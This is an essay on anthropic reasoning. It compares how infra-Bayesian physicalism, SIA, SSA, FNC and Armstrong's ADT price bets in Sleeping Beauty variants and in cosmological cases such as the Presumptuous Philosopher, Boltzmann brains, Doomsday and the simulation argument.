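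At each awakening, the researchers offer Beauty the bet Armstrong uses, a ticket that costs £p and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Beauty is an IBP agent here, so she has a program that takes a history and returns an action. Elga specifies that the drug resets her beliefs to what they were just before she first fell asleep. For a program, this means restoring Sunday's history and adding the observation of waking up. If the coin lands tails, the researchers therefore run the program twice on the same history. Her policy assigns one action to that history, so she can't buy on Monday and refuse on Tuesday.

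An IBP agent isn't responsible for what its program does after a forged history. Beauty's history on Tuesday leaves out Monday's awakening, but it isn't forged, because every step it contains really happened. The history is therefore instantiated, and Beauty is responsible for her choices at both awakenings. Her choice affects which purchases the world records but not the coin, so Proposition 4.1 applies, and heads and tails each keep their prior weight of 1/2.

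Suppose that Beauty sees the result of each bet straight away and then forgets it, and that the experiment is the end of her life, as in Armstrong's version. Her loss is minus the money she sees. (Contributions can have missing mass, which would count as worse than a win if losses could be negative. Adding a constant to the loss prevents this and changes none of the comparisons below.) On heads, she sees a loss of p. On tails, she sees a gain of 1 − p twice, but both awakenings have the same history and count once. Compared with refusing, buying therefore has an expected gain of

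½ × (−p) + ½ × (1 − p) = ½ − p.

She buys at any price below 1/2. It doesn't matter whether she follows the best-off rule or adds up distinct lives, because each world contains only one distinct life.

Now suppose the researchers put her winnings into an account and show her the balance when she wakes on Wednesday. The balance is −p on heads and 2(1 − p) on tails, so buying has an expected gain of

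½ × (−p) + ½ × 2(1 − p) = 1 − 3p/2.

She now buys at any price below 2/3. At 60p, she refuses in the first version and buys in the second, although the tickets are the same and tails has a weight of 1/2 in both. Her choice changes because the Wednesday balance lets her see the second win. *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2*, which builds on Neal's work, similarly argues that the usual betting arguments for 1/2 and 1/3 both use the wrong effective payoffs.

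In terms of prior weights, each of Elga's three predicaments occurs with probability 1/2, so the two equalities in his argument hold. The three numbers add up to 3/2 because Beauty goes through two of the predicaments on tails. To get credences that add up to 1, we have to divide by 3/2, the expected number of awakenings, which gives 1/3 each. Barlow's formula for the thirder's probabilities does this. An agent choosing a policy doesn't need to divide, since dividing every term by the same number doesn't change which policy is best.

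### Learning that it is Monday

Suppose the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday and offer her a ticket only then. The announcement extends her history, and she hears it whether the coin landed heads or tails. Buying at price p has an expected gain of ½ × (−p) + ½ × (1 − p), so she will pay at most 1/2. On tails, she also wakes on Tuesday, but she is offered no ticket then, so that waking adds no gain or loss.

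With identical awakenings and separate results, her limit is therefore 1/2 both before and after she learns the day. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, defends the same two numbers as credences, calling this a hybrid model. According to the essay *sleeping beauty should remain pure*, he argues from a version with a million awakenings on tails. On waking, a thirder is almost certain that the coin landed tails. Someone who follows Lewis starts at 1/2 but becomes almost certain of heads on learning that this is the first awakening. Bostrom thinks neither near-certainty is justified. An IBP agent's limit is 1/2 both on waking and after learning that this is the first awakening, provided the awakenings are identical and it sees each result separately. If it sees the total at the end instead, it will pay up to 1,000,000/1,000,001 for a ticket at each awakening.

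Bostrom's two numbers are hard to reconcile as credences. If heads has a credence of 1/2, and "tails and Monday" is as likely as "heads and Monday", then Tuesday must have a credence of 0. Barlow points out that people who hold this view, known as double halfers, have to redefine conditional probability to avoid being certain that it is Monday. IBP doesn't have this problem, because the tails world has a weight of 1/2 and contains both awakenings, so "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" don't have to divide that weight between them.

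*sleeping beauty should remain pure* also objects that a bookmaker can exploit Bostrom's Beauty with two bets, which Bostrom himself describes:

- Before she knows the day, she can win $10 if it is Monday and the coin landed heads, or lose $20 if it is Monday and the coin landed tails. On Tuesday, no money changes hands.
- After she learns that it is Monday, she can win $15 on tails or lose $15 on heads.

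Her credences are 1/2 for "heads and Monday" and 1/4 for "tails and Monday", so the first bet looks fair (½ × 10 − ¼ × 20 = 0). The second looks fair too. If she accepts both, she loses $5 however the coin lands. Bostrom replies that she should refuse the first bet because she would have to make it twice on tails. The essay answers that a bet on which no money changes hands can't affect the value of the others, and this seems right to me.

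An IBP agent that sees its total winnings on Wednesday refuses the first bet for a simpler reason. The $20 loss occurs whenever the coin lands tails, so it has a weight of 1/2, and the bet is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5 dollars. In general, such an agent compares whole policies, and one available policy is to refuse every bet. A policy that loses money in every world always does worse than that. (Thirders may be safe from this kind of exploitation as well. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, argues that their answer satisfies the standard principles of Bayesian rationality once we represent the problem correctly.)

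The best-off rule gives an odd result if the researchers also offer a ticket on Tuesday and tell Beauty what day it is. On Tuesday, she knows that the coin landed tails, so she buys at any price below £1. One copy therefore wins on tails whatever she does on Monday. Because the rule counts only the best-off copy, Monday's ticket costs her p on heads and gains her nothing on tails, so she refuses it at any price above zero. If she adds up her distinct lives instead, she still pays up to £1/2 on Monday.

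### Red rooms and blue rooms

Philosophers also discuss a version called Technicolour Beauty, in which she sees the colour of her room. Suppose on heads she wakes in a red or a blue room, chosen at random. On tails, she wakes once in each, in a random order. Her policy now has separate entries for red and blue, and there are three cases: heads and red (weight 1/4), heads and blue (1/4), and tails with both colours (1/2).

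First, suppose she adds up distinct lives. Each life counts for a fixed positive amount plus the money she sees in it. The fixed amount satisfies the monotonicity principle by making even a life with a losing ticket worth having, and it cancels out when we compare buying with refusing. Buying in the red room gains

¼ × (−p) + ½ × (1 − p) = ½ − 3p/4,

which is positive below 2/3. The calculation for the blue room is the same, so she buys in both rooms at any price below 2/3. Painting the rooms has raised her limit from 1/2 to 2/3.

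Under the best-off rule, we have to compare whole policies, because what one copy gains depends on how well the other does.

| Policy | Heads, red room (¼) | Heads, blue room (¼) | Tails, best-off copy (½) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy in both colours | −p | −p | 1 − p | ½ − p |
| Buy in red only | −p | 0 | 1 − p | ½ − 3p/4 |
| Never buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Buying only in red rooms beats buying in both colours at any price above zero, and beats never buying at any price below 2/3. Buying only in blue rooms does equally well, so she must choose a colour arbitrarily. If she chooses red, she will pay 65p for a ticket in a red room but refuse to pay a penny for one in a blue room. Since blue is just as good a sign of tails as red, no credence in tails could explain this behaviour. Under the best-off rule, one winner is enough, and a second ticket only adds to what she may lose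 on heads.

The rooms on tails might also differ only some of the time. Let ε be the probability that they look different to her. On tails, there are then 1 + ε distinct lives on average. If she adds them up, buying in every colour gains

½ × (−p) + ½ × (1 + ε)(1 − p),

which is positive when p is below (1 + ε)/(2 + ε). Identical rooms (ε = 0) give 1/2, and rooms that always differ (ε = 1) give 2/3. If the researchers choose the colour independently for each awakening from n equally likely colours, the two rooms match with probability 1/n, so ε = 1 − 1/n. The limit is 0.6 with two colours, about 0.655 with ten and about 0.666 with a hundred. As with the faint speck of dust, a difference that she is unlikely to notice changes her bets very little.

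The best-off rule also gives less extreme advice when the researchers choose between red and blue independently each time. Buying in both colours still gains ½ − p. If she buys in red only, she loses p when the coin lands heads and the room is red (weight 1/4), and gains 1 − p when it lands tails and at least one room is red (weight ½ × ¾ = 3/8). This comes to

3/8 × (1 − p) − ¼ × p = 3/8 − 5p/8.

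She therefore buys in both colours below 1/3, in only one colour between 1/3 and 0.6, and in neither above 0.6.

If the rooms are identical, Beauty can toss her own coin when she wakes and treat the result as the colour. At a price of 40p, always buying gains 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, while buying only when her own coin lands heads gains 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.125. An agent that follows the best-off rule therefore has a reason to randomise, so that its copies don't all take the same risk.

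### Armstrong's agents and the same ticket

ADT counts agents rather than histories. As with the ten rooms, the most Beauty will pay depends on whether she adds up everyone's welfare (2/3) or averages over her copies (1/2). Armstrong finds that she also pays up to 2/3 if she is selfless, meaning she cares only about some cause her winnings could support.

For selfish agents, he imagines two people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are identical apart from their names. On heads, only one of them exists, with equal probability for each. On tails, both exist. A *physically selfish* Sleeping Beauty cares only about Sleeping Beauty. Buying gives her −p in one heads world, 0 in the other and 1 − p on tails. With weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, her expected gain is ½ − 3p/4, so her limit is 2/3. A *psychologically selfish* Sleeping Beauty cares about whichever of them exists on heads, because that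 person is mentally just like her. She gets −p in both heads worlds and 1 − p on tails, for an expected gain of ½ − p, so her limit is 1/2.

These payoffs match the first two rows of the table above. When its awakenings are identical, a selfish IBP agent bets like Armstrong's psychologically selfish agent. With one room of each colour, an agent that follows the best-off rule and buys only in red bets like a physically selfish agent that cares only about the copy in the red room. Armstrong suspects that selfishness isn't a stable idea, since an agent that could change its definition of selfishness would have a reason to. The best-off rule gives this some support, because painting the rooms is enough to move the agent from one kind of selfishness to the other.

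IBP can also reproduce the selfless agent, as long as the total winnings affect which computations the universe runs. The Wednesday balance is a simple example. But IBP can't reproduce the total utilitarian when the awakenings are identical and Beauty sees each result separately, because that agent counts two wins on tails, while under IBP there is only one history in which Beauty sees a win.

The average utilitarian breaks the monotonicity principle, so it needs Ogren's version of IBP. It pays up to 1/2 whether or not the rooms differ, because averaging cancels out the number of lives. It also gives Lewis's unpopular answer a use. If Beauty learns that it is Monday and can buy a ticket only then, she loses p on heads. On tails, her average gain is ½(1 − p), because on Tuesday she gets nothing. Buying is then worth

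½ × (−p) + ½ × ½(1 − p) = ¼ − 3p/4,

so her limit is 1/3. This is the price that someone with Lewis's credence of 2/3 in heads would pay. As a belief about a coin that nobody has tossed yet, that number is hard to accept. As the price for someone who cares about the average, it makes sense, because a win on Monday is spread over two awakenings.

### Is it a defect to be sensitive to detail?

FNC is also sensitive to detail. It tells Beauty to condition on the fact that someone has exactly her experiences. If she sees a red room and has no other distinguishing experiences, her credence in tails is

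P(someone sees red, given tails) / [P(someone sees red, given tails) + P(someone sees red, given heads)].

If tails gives one room of each colour, the agent bets as if the probability of tails were 1/(1 + ½) = 2/3. If the colours of the two rooms are chosen independently, the probability is ¾/(¾ + ½) = 0.6. If the awakenings are identical, it is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

| | Identical rooms | Two colours, chosen independently | One room of each colour |
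|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, adding up distinct lives: highest price | 1/2 | 0.6 | 2/3 |
| FNC: credence in tails | 1/2 | 0.6 | 2/3 |
| ADT, selfless, total utilitarian or physically selfish: highest price | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| ADT, average utilitarian or psychologically selfish: highest price | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first two rows match because both methods ignore repetition. An IBP agent that adds up distinct lives counts a red-room life once if it occurs at all, so that life's weight under each coin outcome is the probability that someone sees red. Neal considers the arguments for 1/3 conclusive, and FNC supports that answer for people but not for software with identical awakenings.

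In another of Neal's examples, you take part in an experiment with between 1 and 20 subjects, each number equally likely beforehand. Each subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on some subject getting this sequence, the probability of 20 subjects is 0.0690 and that of one subject is 0.0093, a ratio of about 7 to 1. If you condition on everything you remember, the probabilities are 0.0952 and 0.0048, a ratio of 20 to 1. Neal calls the first calculation invalid because a human subject knows far more about herself than three coin tosses. But if the subjects were runs of one program that received no input except the tosses, an IBP agent that added up distinct lives would bet according to the first calculation.

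Barlow thinks this kind of conditioning is a mistake. Beauty observes that *her* room is red, which is a stronger fact than that some room is red, and conditioning on the weaker fact when she knows the stronger one can give a badly wrong answer. He adds that "someone sees red" and "someone sees blue" can both be true, so the two resulting credences cannot be combined into the one she should have before she looks.

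This leads to a sure loss for a follower of FNC who bets at her credences. Suppose there is one room of each colour on tails, and Beauty wakes in the dark. Her credence in heads is 1/2, so she pays 45p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads. When the light comes on, her credence in tails rises to 2/3 whichever colour she sees, so she pays 60p for a ticket that pays £1 on tails. She has spent £1.05 on two tickets that will pay £1 between them.

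An IBP agent that adds up distinct lives avoids this trap. It chooses its policy in advance, knowing that the light will come on and that tails will therefore produce two distinct lives, even though both copies make their first choice in the dark. A heads ticket at price q therefore gains ½ × (1 − q) + ½ × 2 × (−q) = ½ − 3q/2. The agent refuses the ticket at any price above 1/3, so it doesn't pay the 45p. For the same reason, it would already pay up to 2/3 for a tails ticket in the dark. The price it will pay depends on whether the copies' lives ever differ, and doesn't change when it sees the colour.

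So the sensitivity is a defect in a rule for forming beliefs, because the colour of a wall shouldn't change anyone's opinion about a coin in this way. In IBP, it doesn't lead to inconsistent bets, but it reflects a questionable way of valuing copies. Someone who cares twice as much about two wins as about one would presumably still do so if the walls were the same colour. Armstrong's total utilitarian would, unlike an IBP agent of this kind.

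A puzzle by Pittard, which Barlow calls Four Beauties, shows a problem this can cause. Four people go to sleep, and the researchers secretly choose one of them at random as the Waker. Three times during the night, they wake the Waker and one other person, a different one each time, and both then forget the awakening. Suppose Ann wakes and sees Bob. One of them must be the Waker, and they have the same information, so by common sense each has a 1/2 chance of being the Waker. Under the halfer rule that Barlow studies, Ann gives herself a 1/4 chance and Bob a 3/4 chance, while Bob gives himself 1/4 and Ann 3/4.

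Suppose that Ann and Bob are IBP agents with different programs, and that each cares only about the money it sees and adds up its distinct lives. Each can buy a ticket at price p that pays £1 if its owner is the Waker. The case where Ann is the Waker and the case where Bob is the Waker each have a weight of 1/4. When Ann sees Bob, buying her ticket gains her ¼ × (1 − p) − ¼ × p, so she pays up to £1/2. Bob also pays up to £1/2, so they agree with each other and with common sense.

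But if the room is dark and silent, Ann can't tell who is with her. The case where she is the Waker has a weight of 1/4, and her three awakenings in it count only once because they are identical. The case where she isn't has a weight of 3/4, and in it she wakes once and loses p. Her limit falls to 1/4, and so does Bob's. If tickets cost 40p, they both refuse, although one of the two tickets is certain to win £1 and the pair would cost 80p.

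## Does the agent's existence tell it how many observers there are?

Sleeping Beauty wakes up however the coin lands, so being awake gives an IBP agent no reason to favour heads or tails. Under some theories of cosmology, however, the agent may never exist. Kosoy and Appel claim that a hypothesis has more influence on the agent's choice of policy if it makes the agent's existence likely, but usually has less if it predicts so many copies of the agent that everything happens whatever the agent does. The first effect favours theories with many observers, and the second counts against them.

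### Existence as evidence

A Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted. On AXRP, Kosoy uses the theory of evolution to show what is wrong with this. Evolution explains why we exist, which is a reason to believe it, and believing it lets us predict that bacteria will become resistant to an overused antibiotic. A Cartesian agent's hypotheses don't cover anything before its first observation, so it can't favour a theory for explaining where the agent came from.

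A selfish IBP agent can ignore any universe that never runs its program, since its loss there is the same under every policy. As *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* explains, the agent therefore optimises mainly for hypotheses under which it has influence. Suppose two hypotheses have equal prior weight, and the universe runs the agent with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. If the same amount is at stake under both, the first gets nine times as much weight in the agent's decisions, which is the same ratio a Bayesian would get by conditioning on "I exist".

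### One planet or a thousand

Kosoy and Appel give no numbers, but their definitions determine how much difference extra planets make. Suppose two hypotheses have equal prior weight, and the universe has one planet under the first and a thousand under the second. Each planet independently has a probability of 0.001 of running the agent's program, and every run has the same history. The agent bets on which hypothesis is true and sees the result at once. Its bet doesn't affect which planets run its program, so Proposition 4.1 applies.

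SIA multiplies each prior weight by the expected number of copies, which is 0.001 with one planet and 1 with a thousand. It therefore favours the thousand planets by 1,000 to 1. IBP counts identical copies once, so it uses the probability that at least one planet runs the agent. With n planets and a probability p for each, this is

P(at least one run) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a thousand planets it comes to 0.632, so IBP favours them by about 632 to 1.

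| Planets under the second hypothesis | SIA's odds against one planet | IBP's odds against one planet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 to 1 | 9.96 to 1 |
| 100 | 100 to 1 | 95 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 | 632 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |

The two rules nearly agree as long as a second run is unlikely. IBP's ratio can't exceed 1/p, which is 1,000 here, because the probability that the agent exists somewhere can't exceed 1, however many planets there are.

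The planets also have to be independent. If a single random event at the beginning of the universe determined whether all the planets ran the agent or none did, the agent would exist with probability 0.001 under both hypotheses. IBP would then give even odds, while SIA would still favour the thousand planets by 1,000 to 1.

The ceiling rises as the agent's history becomes more detailed. Suppose each run includes 20 coin tosses. The probability that a given planet runs the agent with a particular sequence of results is about one in a billion. An agent that adds up distinct lives and bets after seeing its own sequence therefore favours a million planets over one by almost a million to one. The same sensitivity to detail changed Beauty's bets when the researchers painted her rooms.

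### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA concerns a philosopher who settles a question in cosmology without making any astronomical observations. In Neal's version, two theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well. Theory A predicts about ten trillion intelligent species, and theory B predicts about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes that A is a trillion times more likely. If an experiment then appears to refute A, he still believes A, because the chance of fraud, incompetence or bad luck in the experiment is much greater than one in a trillion.

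In *A Stranger Priority*, Carlsmith (2022) argues that SIA is better than SSA and that we should consider accepting SIA's verdict in the Presumptuous Philosopher case. He compares this verdict to the "repugnant conclusion" in population ethics, which says that a large enough number of barely good lives is better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Some philosophers accept that conclusion because the theories that avoid it have worse consequences. Carlsmith thinks the alternatives to SIA may likewise be worse, given SSA's trouble with reference classes.

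He also points out that the philosopher reasons just as a thirder does in Sleeping Beauty, and that this reasoning doesn't stop working at any particular number of awakenings. In Bostrom's version with a million awakenings, both thirders and followers of Lewis end up almost certain about the coin, and *The Unpresumptuous Philosopher* concludes that the two camps are equally presumptuous. Extreme confidence therefore can't count against SIA without also counting against Lewis's view.

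Anyone who accepts 1/3 as a credence will find the argument from Sleeping Beauty hard to reject. An IBP agent can reject it when the awakenings are identical and it sees each result separately, because the most it will pay for a tails ticket then stays at 1/2. When the awakenings differ, an agent that adds up distinct lives will pay more as their number grows, and Carlsmith's reasoning applies to it too.

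The answer IBP gives about the two cosmological theories depends on how likely a given species is to produce the philosopher, which means producing a run of his program on exactly his history.

| Chance that a given species produces him | SIA's odds for A over B | IBP's odds for A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a trillion to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.001 | a trillion to 1 | about 100 to 1 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | a trillion to 1 | about a trillion to 1 |

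In the first row he is certain to exist under either theory, so he learns nothing from existing. The last row is the realistic case for a human with decades of detailed memories. IBP therefore makes a human philosopher about as presumptuous as SIA does. It makes an agent less presumptuous than SIA does only when the agent is a program that is likely to run in many places with the same input.

Neal thinks SIA's result is correct when the two theories describe universes of the same size but with different densities of observers, and that no clear conclusion follows when the sizes differ. IBP doesn't make this distinction, because the formula depends on the number of places where the agent might run, not on how close together they are.

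Carlsmith also discusses a more extreme version of the objection, in which someone tells you that your cupboard contains an unimaginably large number of exact copies of you. IBP handles this version better than SIA does. Under SIA, the claim gains weight in proportion to the number of copies, and the speaker can easily name a larger number. The copies give the claim no extra weight for an IBP agent, because the agent exists with or without them.

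### When everything happens anyway

Evidence works differently when there are many copies. In the middle row of the table, theory A predicts about ten billion runs of the philosopher. Suppose an experiment refutes A, but such experiments give the wrong result once in a million times. If A is true, about 10,000 of the runs will still see it refuted. Under A, the history "the experiment refuted A" is therefore almost certain to occur in some run, just as the philosopher's history before the experiment was.

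If the philosopher adds up distinct lives, he therefore still favours A by about 100 to 1 after seeing the result. A follower of SIA starts at a trillion to 1 and drops to a million to 1. IBP's ceiling makes its philosopher's initial odds less extreme, but it also makes them respond less to evidence. An error rate of one in a trillion would bring both philosophers to roughly even odds.

The best-off rule, which counts only the best-off copy, leads to different behaviour. Suppose the philosopher can buy a ticket that pays £1 if theory B is true, and he plans to buy it only if he sees A refuted. Under A, some copies see A confirmed and don't buy. They are better off than the copies that buy a losing ticket, so buying after a refutation doesn't lower the outcome that counts. Under B he gains from buying, so he buys at any price below £1. He would also buy after a coin landed heads, because under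 A some copies toss tails and don't buy. The coin gives no evidence about either theory, so his buying after a refutation doesn't show that he is responding to the evidence.

The extreme case is a universe that realises every possible sequence of observations. Suppose an agent can take a medicine, and its loss is 2 if it feels well and 8 if it feels ill. In an ordinary universe, it feels well only if it takes the medicine. In the universe that realises every sequence, some copies feel well and others feel ill whether or not they take it, so the best-off copy has a loss of 2 either way. Even if this universe has a prior weight of 0.99, it doesn't affect the choice, and the agent takes the medicine because of the remaining 0.01. The result is the same if the agent adds up the losses of distinct lives, because both observations follow either action and the total doesn't change.

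Kosoy and Appel mention an exception in a footnote. A universe where everything happens keeps its influence if the loss depends only on the agent's actions and not on its observations. They call such loss functions contrived.

The exception is broader than that suggests, because a small direct concern with actions is enough. Suppose the agent also assigns a loss of 1 to taking the medicine, regardless of what it observes. In the ordinary universe, which has weight 0.01, taking it reduces the loss from 8 to 3, so the expected loss falls by 0.05. In the other universe, taking it raises the loss from 2 to 3, so the expected loss rises by 0.99. The agent therefore refuses the medicine. The problem would disappear if the agent disliked only the bitter taste, since the taste is an observation and some copy would take the medicine and taste nothing. But an agent might care about keeping a promise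 whether or not it ever sees the results, which doesn't seem contrived. Such an agent would make its decisions largely for a universe in which it can't affect what anyone experiences.

Infinite universes cause more trouble for SIA than for IBP in one respect. Under SIA, if you give a positive prior to any theory on which the universe contains infinitely many copies of you, you become certain that it does, and then you can't compare one infinite universe with another. In Carlsmith's example, God tosses a coin and presses a button that creates infinitely many copies of you, once on heads and twice on tails. SIA gives no odds for the coin, because both numbers of copies are infinite. IBP gives even odds, since you exist either way. Under IBP, your existence alone also never makes you certain that the universe is infinite, since it can favor an infinite universe over a finite one by a factor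 of at most 1 divided by your chance of existing in the finite one.

Tomasik suggests acting as if the multiverse is big, because more copies of you then make the same decision and it affects more. An IBP agent does the opposite and neglects very large universes. Both approaches depend on stakes rather than evidence, but Tomasik adds up the effects of all the copies, whereas an IBP agent counts identical effects once and finds that they would have occurred anyway.

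### Boltzmann brains

Cosmology gives a realistic example of a world where everything may happen. *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains* (Elga 2024) describes "large cosmologies", in which the universe is so big and lasts so long that almost any finite arrangement of matter forms repeatedly by chance. If such a theory is true, the vast majority of beings with your experiences and apparent memories are Boltzmann brains. It seems to follow that you are probably one of them.

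Some replies accept the rule behind this reasoning and use it against the cosmology. In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) define an observer's "subjective state" as everything she believes about herself and her surroundings at one instant. They say she should predict her future as if she were chosen at random from all the observers at particular instants who share that state. When a theory allows several possible universes, they weight each universe by how many of these it contains, which amounts to SIA. They defend the rule by arguing that, if the theory is correct, the rule maximises the expected fraction of observers who predict correctly. They also argue for rejecting theories on which Boltzmann brains predominate.

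Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024) argue in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain* that your evidence can confirm that you have vast numbers of Boltzmann duplicates without confirming that you are one.

IBP does not assign a credence to "I am a Boltzmann brain". One can instead ask whether such brains should affect what the agent does. The continuity condition excludes a brain with false memories unless the universe also runs the remembered life step by step. In a large universe, other brains may run that life.

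Suppose a brain remembers two earlier decisions. A second brain could form near a distant star with only the first observation in its memory, make the first decision and fall apart. A third could form billions of years earlier, remember the first decision and make the second. Each needs to last only long enough to compute one action. Kosoy and Appel don't discuss this case, but these scattered brains satisfy Definition 1.5 as long as their decisions match what the original brain remembers.

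Such sets of brains should also be common if a shorter memory requires a less special arrangement of matter. If each additional bit of memory halves the chance that a brain forms, brains with all but the last 20 bits are about a million times as common as brains with the full memory. A universe large enough to produce the full memory by chance will almost certainly produce the shorter ones too. So the continuity condition rules out an isolated forgery, but it doesn't rule out forgeries in a universe that large.

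Boltzmann brains still have little effect on a selfish agent, which can act as if it were an ordinary inhabitant of an ordinary universe. A brain that falls apart after one decision never sees the result, and the original loss function assigns it the loss of the worst life that could have followed. For most decisions, that worst life is equally bad whichever action the brain takes. If the universe is large enough for scattered brains to together produce every possible sequence of observations, those sequences occur whatever the agent does, so the hypothesis that it lives in such a universe doesn't affect its choice.

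This answer is good for everyday decisions but poor for cosmology. Suppose the data favour a large cosmology over its rivals by 99 to 1, and someone sells a ticket that pays £1 if the large cosmology is true. Under that theory, some copy sees itself win £1 whether or not the agent buys the ticket. Under the other theories, the ticket loses. A selfish agent that cares only about what it observes therefore won't buy the ticket at any price, however strong the evidence becomes. Azhar and colleagues want a method for testing theories of very large universes, and such an agent's choices can't provide one.

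### The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument uses an observer's position among all the humans who will ever live. Neal reports that the philosopher John Leslie, who developed it at length, credits it to the physicist Brandon Carter. You are roughly the 60 billionth human being. Suppose there will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans in total, and that ordinary evidence about risks such as asteroids and wars makes the two totals equally likely.

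Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, you reason as if you were a random draw from everyone who will ever live. The chance of drawing your exact position is 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large. The odds, which started even, become 1,000 to 1 in favour of the smaller total, so humanity probably won't last long. SIA first multiplies the weight of the larger total by 1,000, because it contains 1,000 times as many people you might have been. The two factors cancel, so the odds stay even.

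Neal considers the argument absurd, mainly because its conclusion depends on the reference class. If the class includes all intelligent species, for example, the argument works only if their extinction dates are uncertain in the same way as ours.

Nobody appears to have published an IBP treatment of the argument, but the answer follows from how the agent locates itself. Suppose an IBP agent is alive today and knows roughly how many people came before it. The two hypotheses agree about everything up to the present, so they give the same probability q that the universe runs the agent's program on its actual history. They differ only in how many people live later. Those later people can see that far more than 60 billion people preceded them, so they run other programs, or at least have other histories, and don't change q. Each hypothesis therefore has a decision weight of ½ × q, and the odds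 stay even.

The agent gets there without two large factors that cancel, unless it begins without knowing its position. Suppose it wakes in a dark room, and every human who ever lives has the same tiny chance of being a run of its program in that room. The larger total then gives it 1,000 times as many chances to exist, so it favours that total by almost 1,000 to 1. When it learns that it is about the 60 billionth human, its history becomes one that is equally likely under both hypotheses, and the odds return to even. (This assumes that it adds up distinct lives or that there is at most one run.)

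The Doomsday argument does work for an outsider. Suppose an alien that runs on IBP has access to a complete record of humanity, picks one human at random and learns only that this was the 60 billionth. That result is 1,000 times as likely if the total is 200 billion as if it is 200 trillion, so the alien favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. SSA gives the right answer here because the alien's history contains a real random draw. No such draw selected you from the human race, so the argument fails when you apply it to yourself. *Noonday argument*, which assigns weights to an observer's possible locations, also concludes that the Doomsday argument fails when people apply it to themselves but can succeed for an external observer.

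### An early filter or a late one

SIA also leads to a doomsday argument, due to Katja Grace. We see no other civilisations, so something must prevent most planets from producing visible ones. This filter may come early, if intelligent life rarely evolves, or late, if civilisations like ours usually destroy themselves before they spread through space. SIA favours a late filter because it allows many more civilisations to reach our stage, and this makes it more likely that we will destroy ourselves too.

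For example, take a million planets and two hypotheses with equal prior weight:

- With an early filter, one planet in a million reaches our stage, and its civilisation always goes on to spread.
- With a late filter, one planet in a thousand reaches our stage, and one in a thousand of those civilisations goes on to spread.

The early and late filters both predict one visible civilisation on average, so an empty sky doesn't help us choose between them. But the early filter leads to an average of one civilisation at our stage, while the late filter leads to a thousand, so SIA favours the late filter by 1,000 to 1.

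IBP avoids the first argument but not this one. Each civilisation at our stage is another chance for the universe to run the agent on its present history. If that chance is 0.001 per civilisation, IBP favours the late filter by about 632 to 1, as with the thousand planets. For an agent with detailed memories, the chance is far smaller and the ratio is close to 1,000 to 1. Only an agent that almost any civilisation would produce, with the same history, could mostly ignore the argument. If every civilisation at our stage ran such an agent, the ratio would be about 1.6 to 1.

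Neal reaches a similar but milder conclusion with FNC. He uses the fact that we haven't met other intelligent species to estimate how densely they occur in the galaxy, and finds some grounds for pessimism about our future. He regards this as a conclusion from empirical evidence rather than a form of the Doomsday argument. The same holds in IBP, since the result depends on how many civilisations reach our stage, not on how many people come after us.

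So far, the agent has cared only about itself. Suppose it also cares about future people, and can pay for a project that gives each of them a small benefit. If humanity will number 200 billion in total, about 140 billion people are still to come. If it will number 200 trillion, almost 200 trillion are still to come, about 1,400 times as many. An agent that adds up benefits will therefore decide whether to fund the project almost entirely on the assumption that humanity has a long future. But its evidence about the total hasn't changed. If someone who knew the total offered it a ticket that paid £1, to spend only on itself, if the total was 200 trillion, it would still pay at most 50p for the ticket.

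The stakes can also offset the evidence for a late filter. Suppose the project helps only people who live after our civilisation has spread through space. An agent with detailed memories initially gives the late-filter hypothesis about 1,000 times the weight of the early-filter one, but if the filter is late, our civilisation has only a one in a thousand chance of spreading. The two hypotheses therefore count about equally in the decision. If the agent can instead work on getting humanity through a late filter, only the late-filter hypothesis matters, because humanity has already passed an early one.

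## Does it matter whether the agent is in a simulation?

A civilisation that gets past every filter may run detailed simulations of people like its ancestors. If it runs enough of them, most people who seem to be living in the early twenty-first century are simulated. For an IBP agent, being in a simulation makes no difference in itself, but what the simulators do next can matter a great deal.

### The simulation argument

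Bostrom published his simulation argument in 2003. He assumes that simulated people could be conscious, and that a technologically mature civilisation could run huge numbers of them with a tiny part of its computing power. He concludes that at least one of these claims is true:

- Almost no civilisations at our stage reach technological maturity.
- Almost no mature civilisations devote a significant share of their resources to simulating their ancestors.
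- Almost all observers with experiences like ours are simulated.

Carlsmith sets out the formula behind this. Let a be the fraction of civilisations that reach maturity, b the fraction of those that want to simulate their ancestors, and N the average number of simulations that each of these runs. The fraction of observers who are simulated is then

abN / (abN + 1).

If one civilisation in a hundred reaches maturity, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each of these runs a million, the fraction is 100/101. The formula assumes that civilisations that run simulations and those that don't have early populations of about the same size. In Carlsmith's counterexample, a civilisation of ten people simulates itself a thousand times, while another of a billion people runs no simulations. The formula gives 500/501, but only about one person in 100,000 is simulated.

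Bostrom uses a "bland indifference principle" to get from the fraction to a credence. If a fraction x of observers with human-type experiences are simulated, and nothing suggests that your own experiences are more or less likely to be simulated than anyone else's, your credence that you are simulated should be x. Weatherson points out in *Are You a Sim?* that information about yourself should override such proportions. For example, someone may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and still be confident that she does. This refutes an unrestricted principle, but Bostrom's applies only to people who have no such information.

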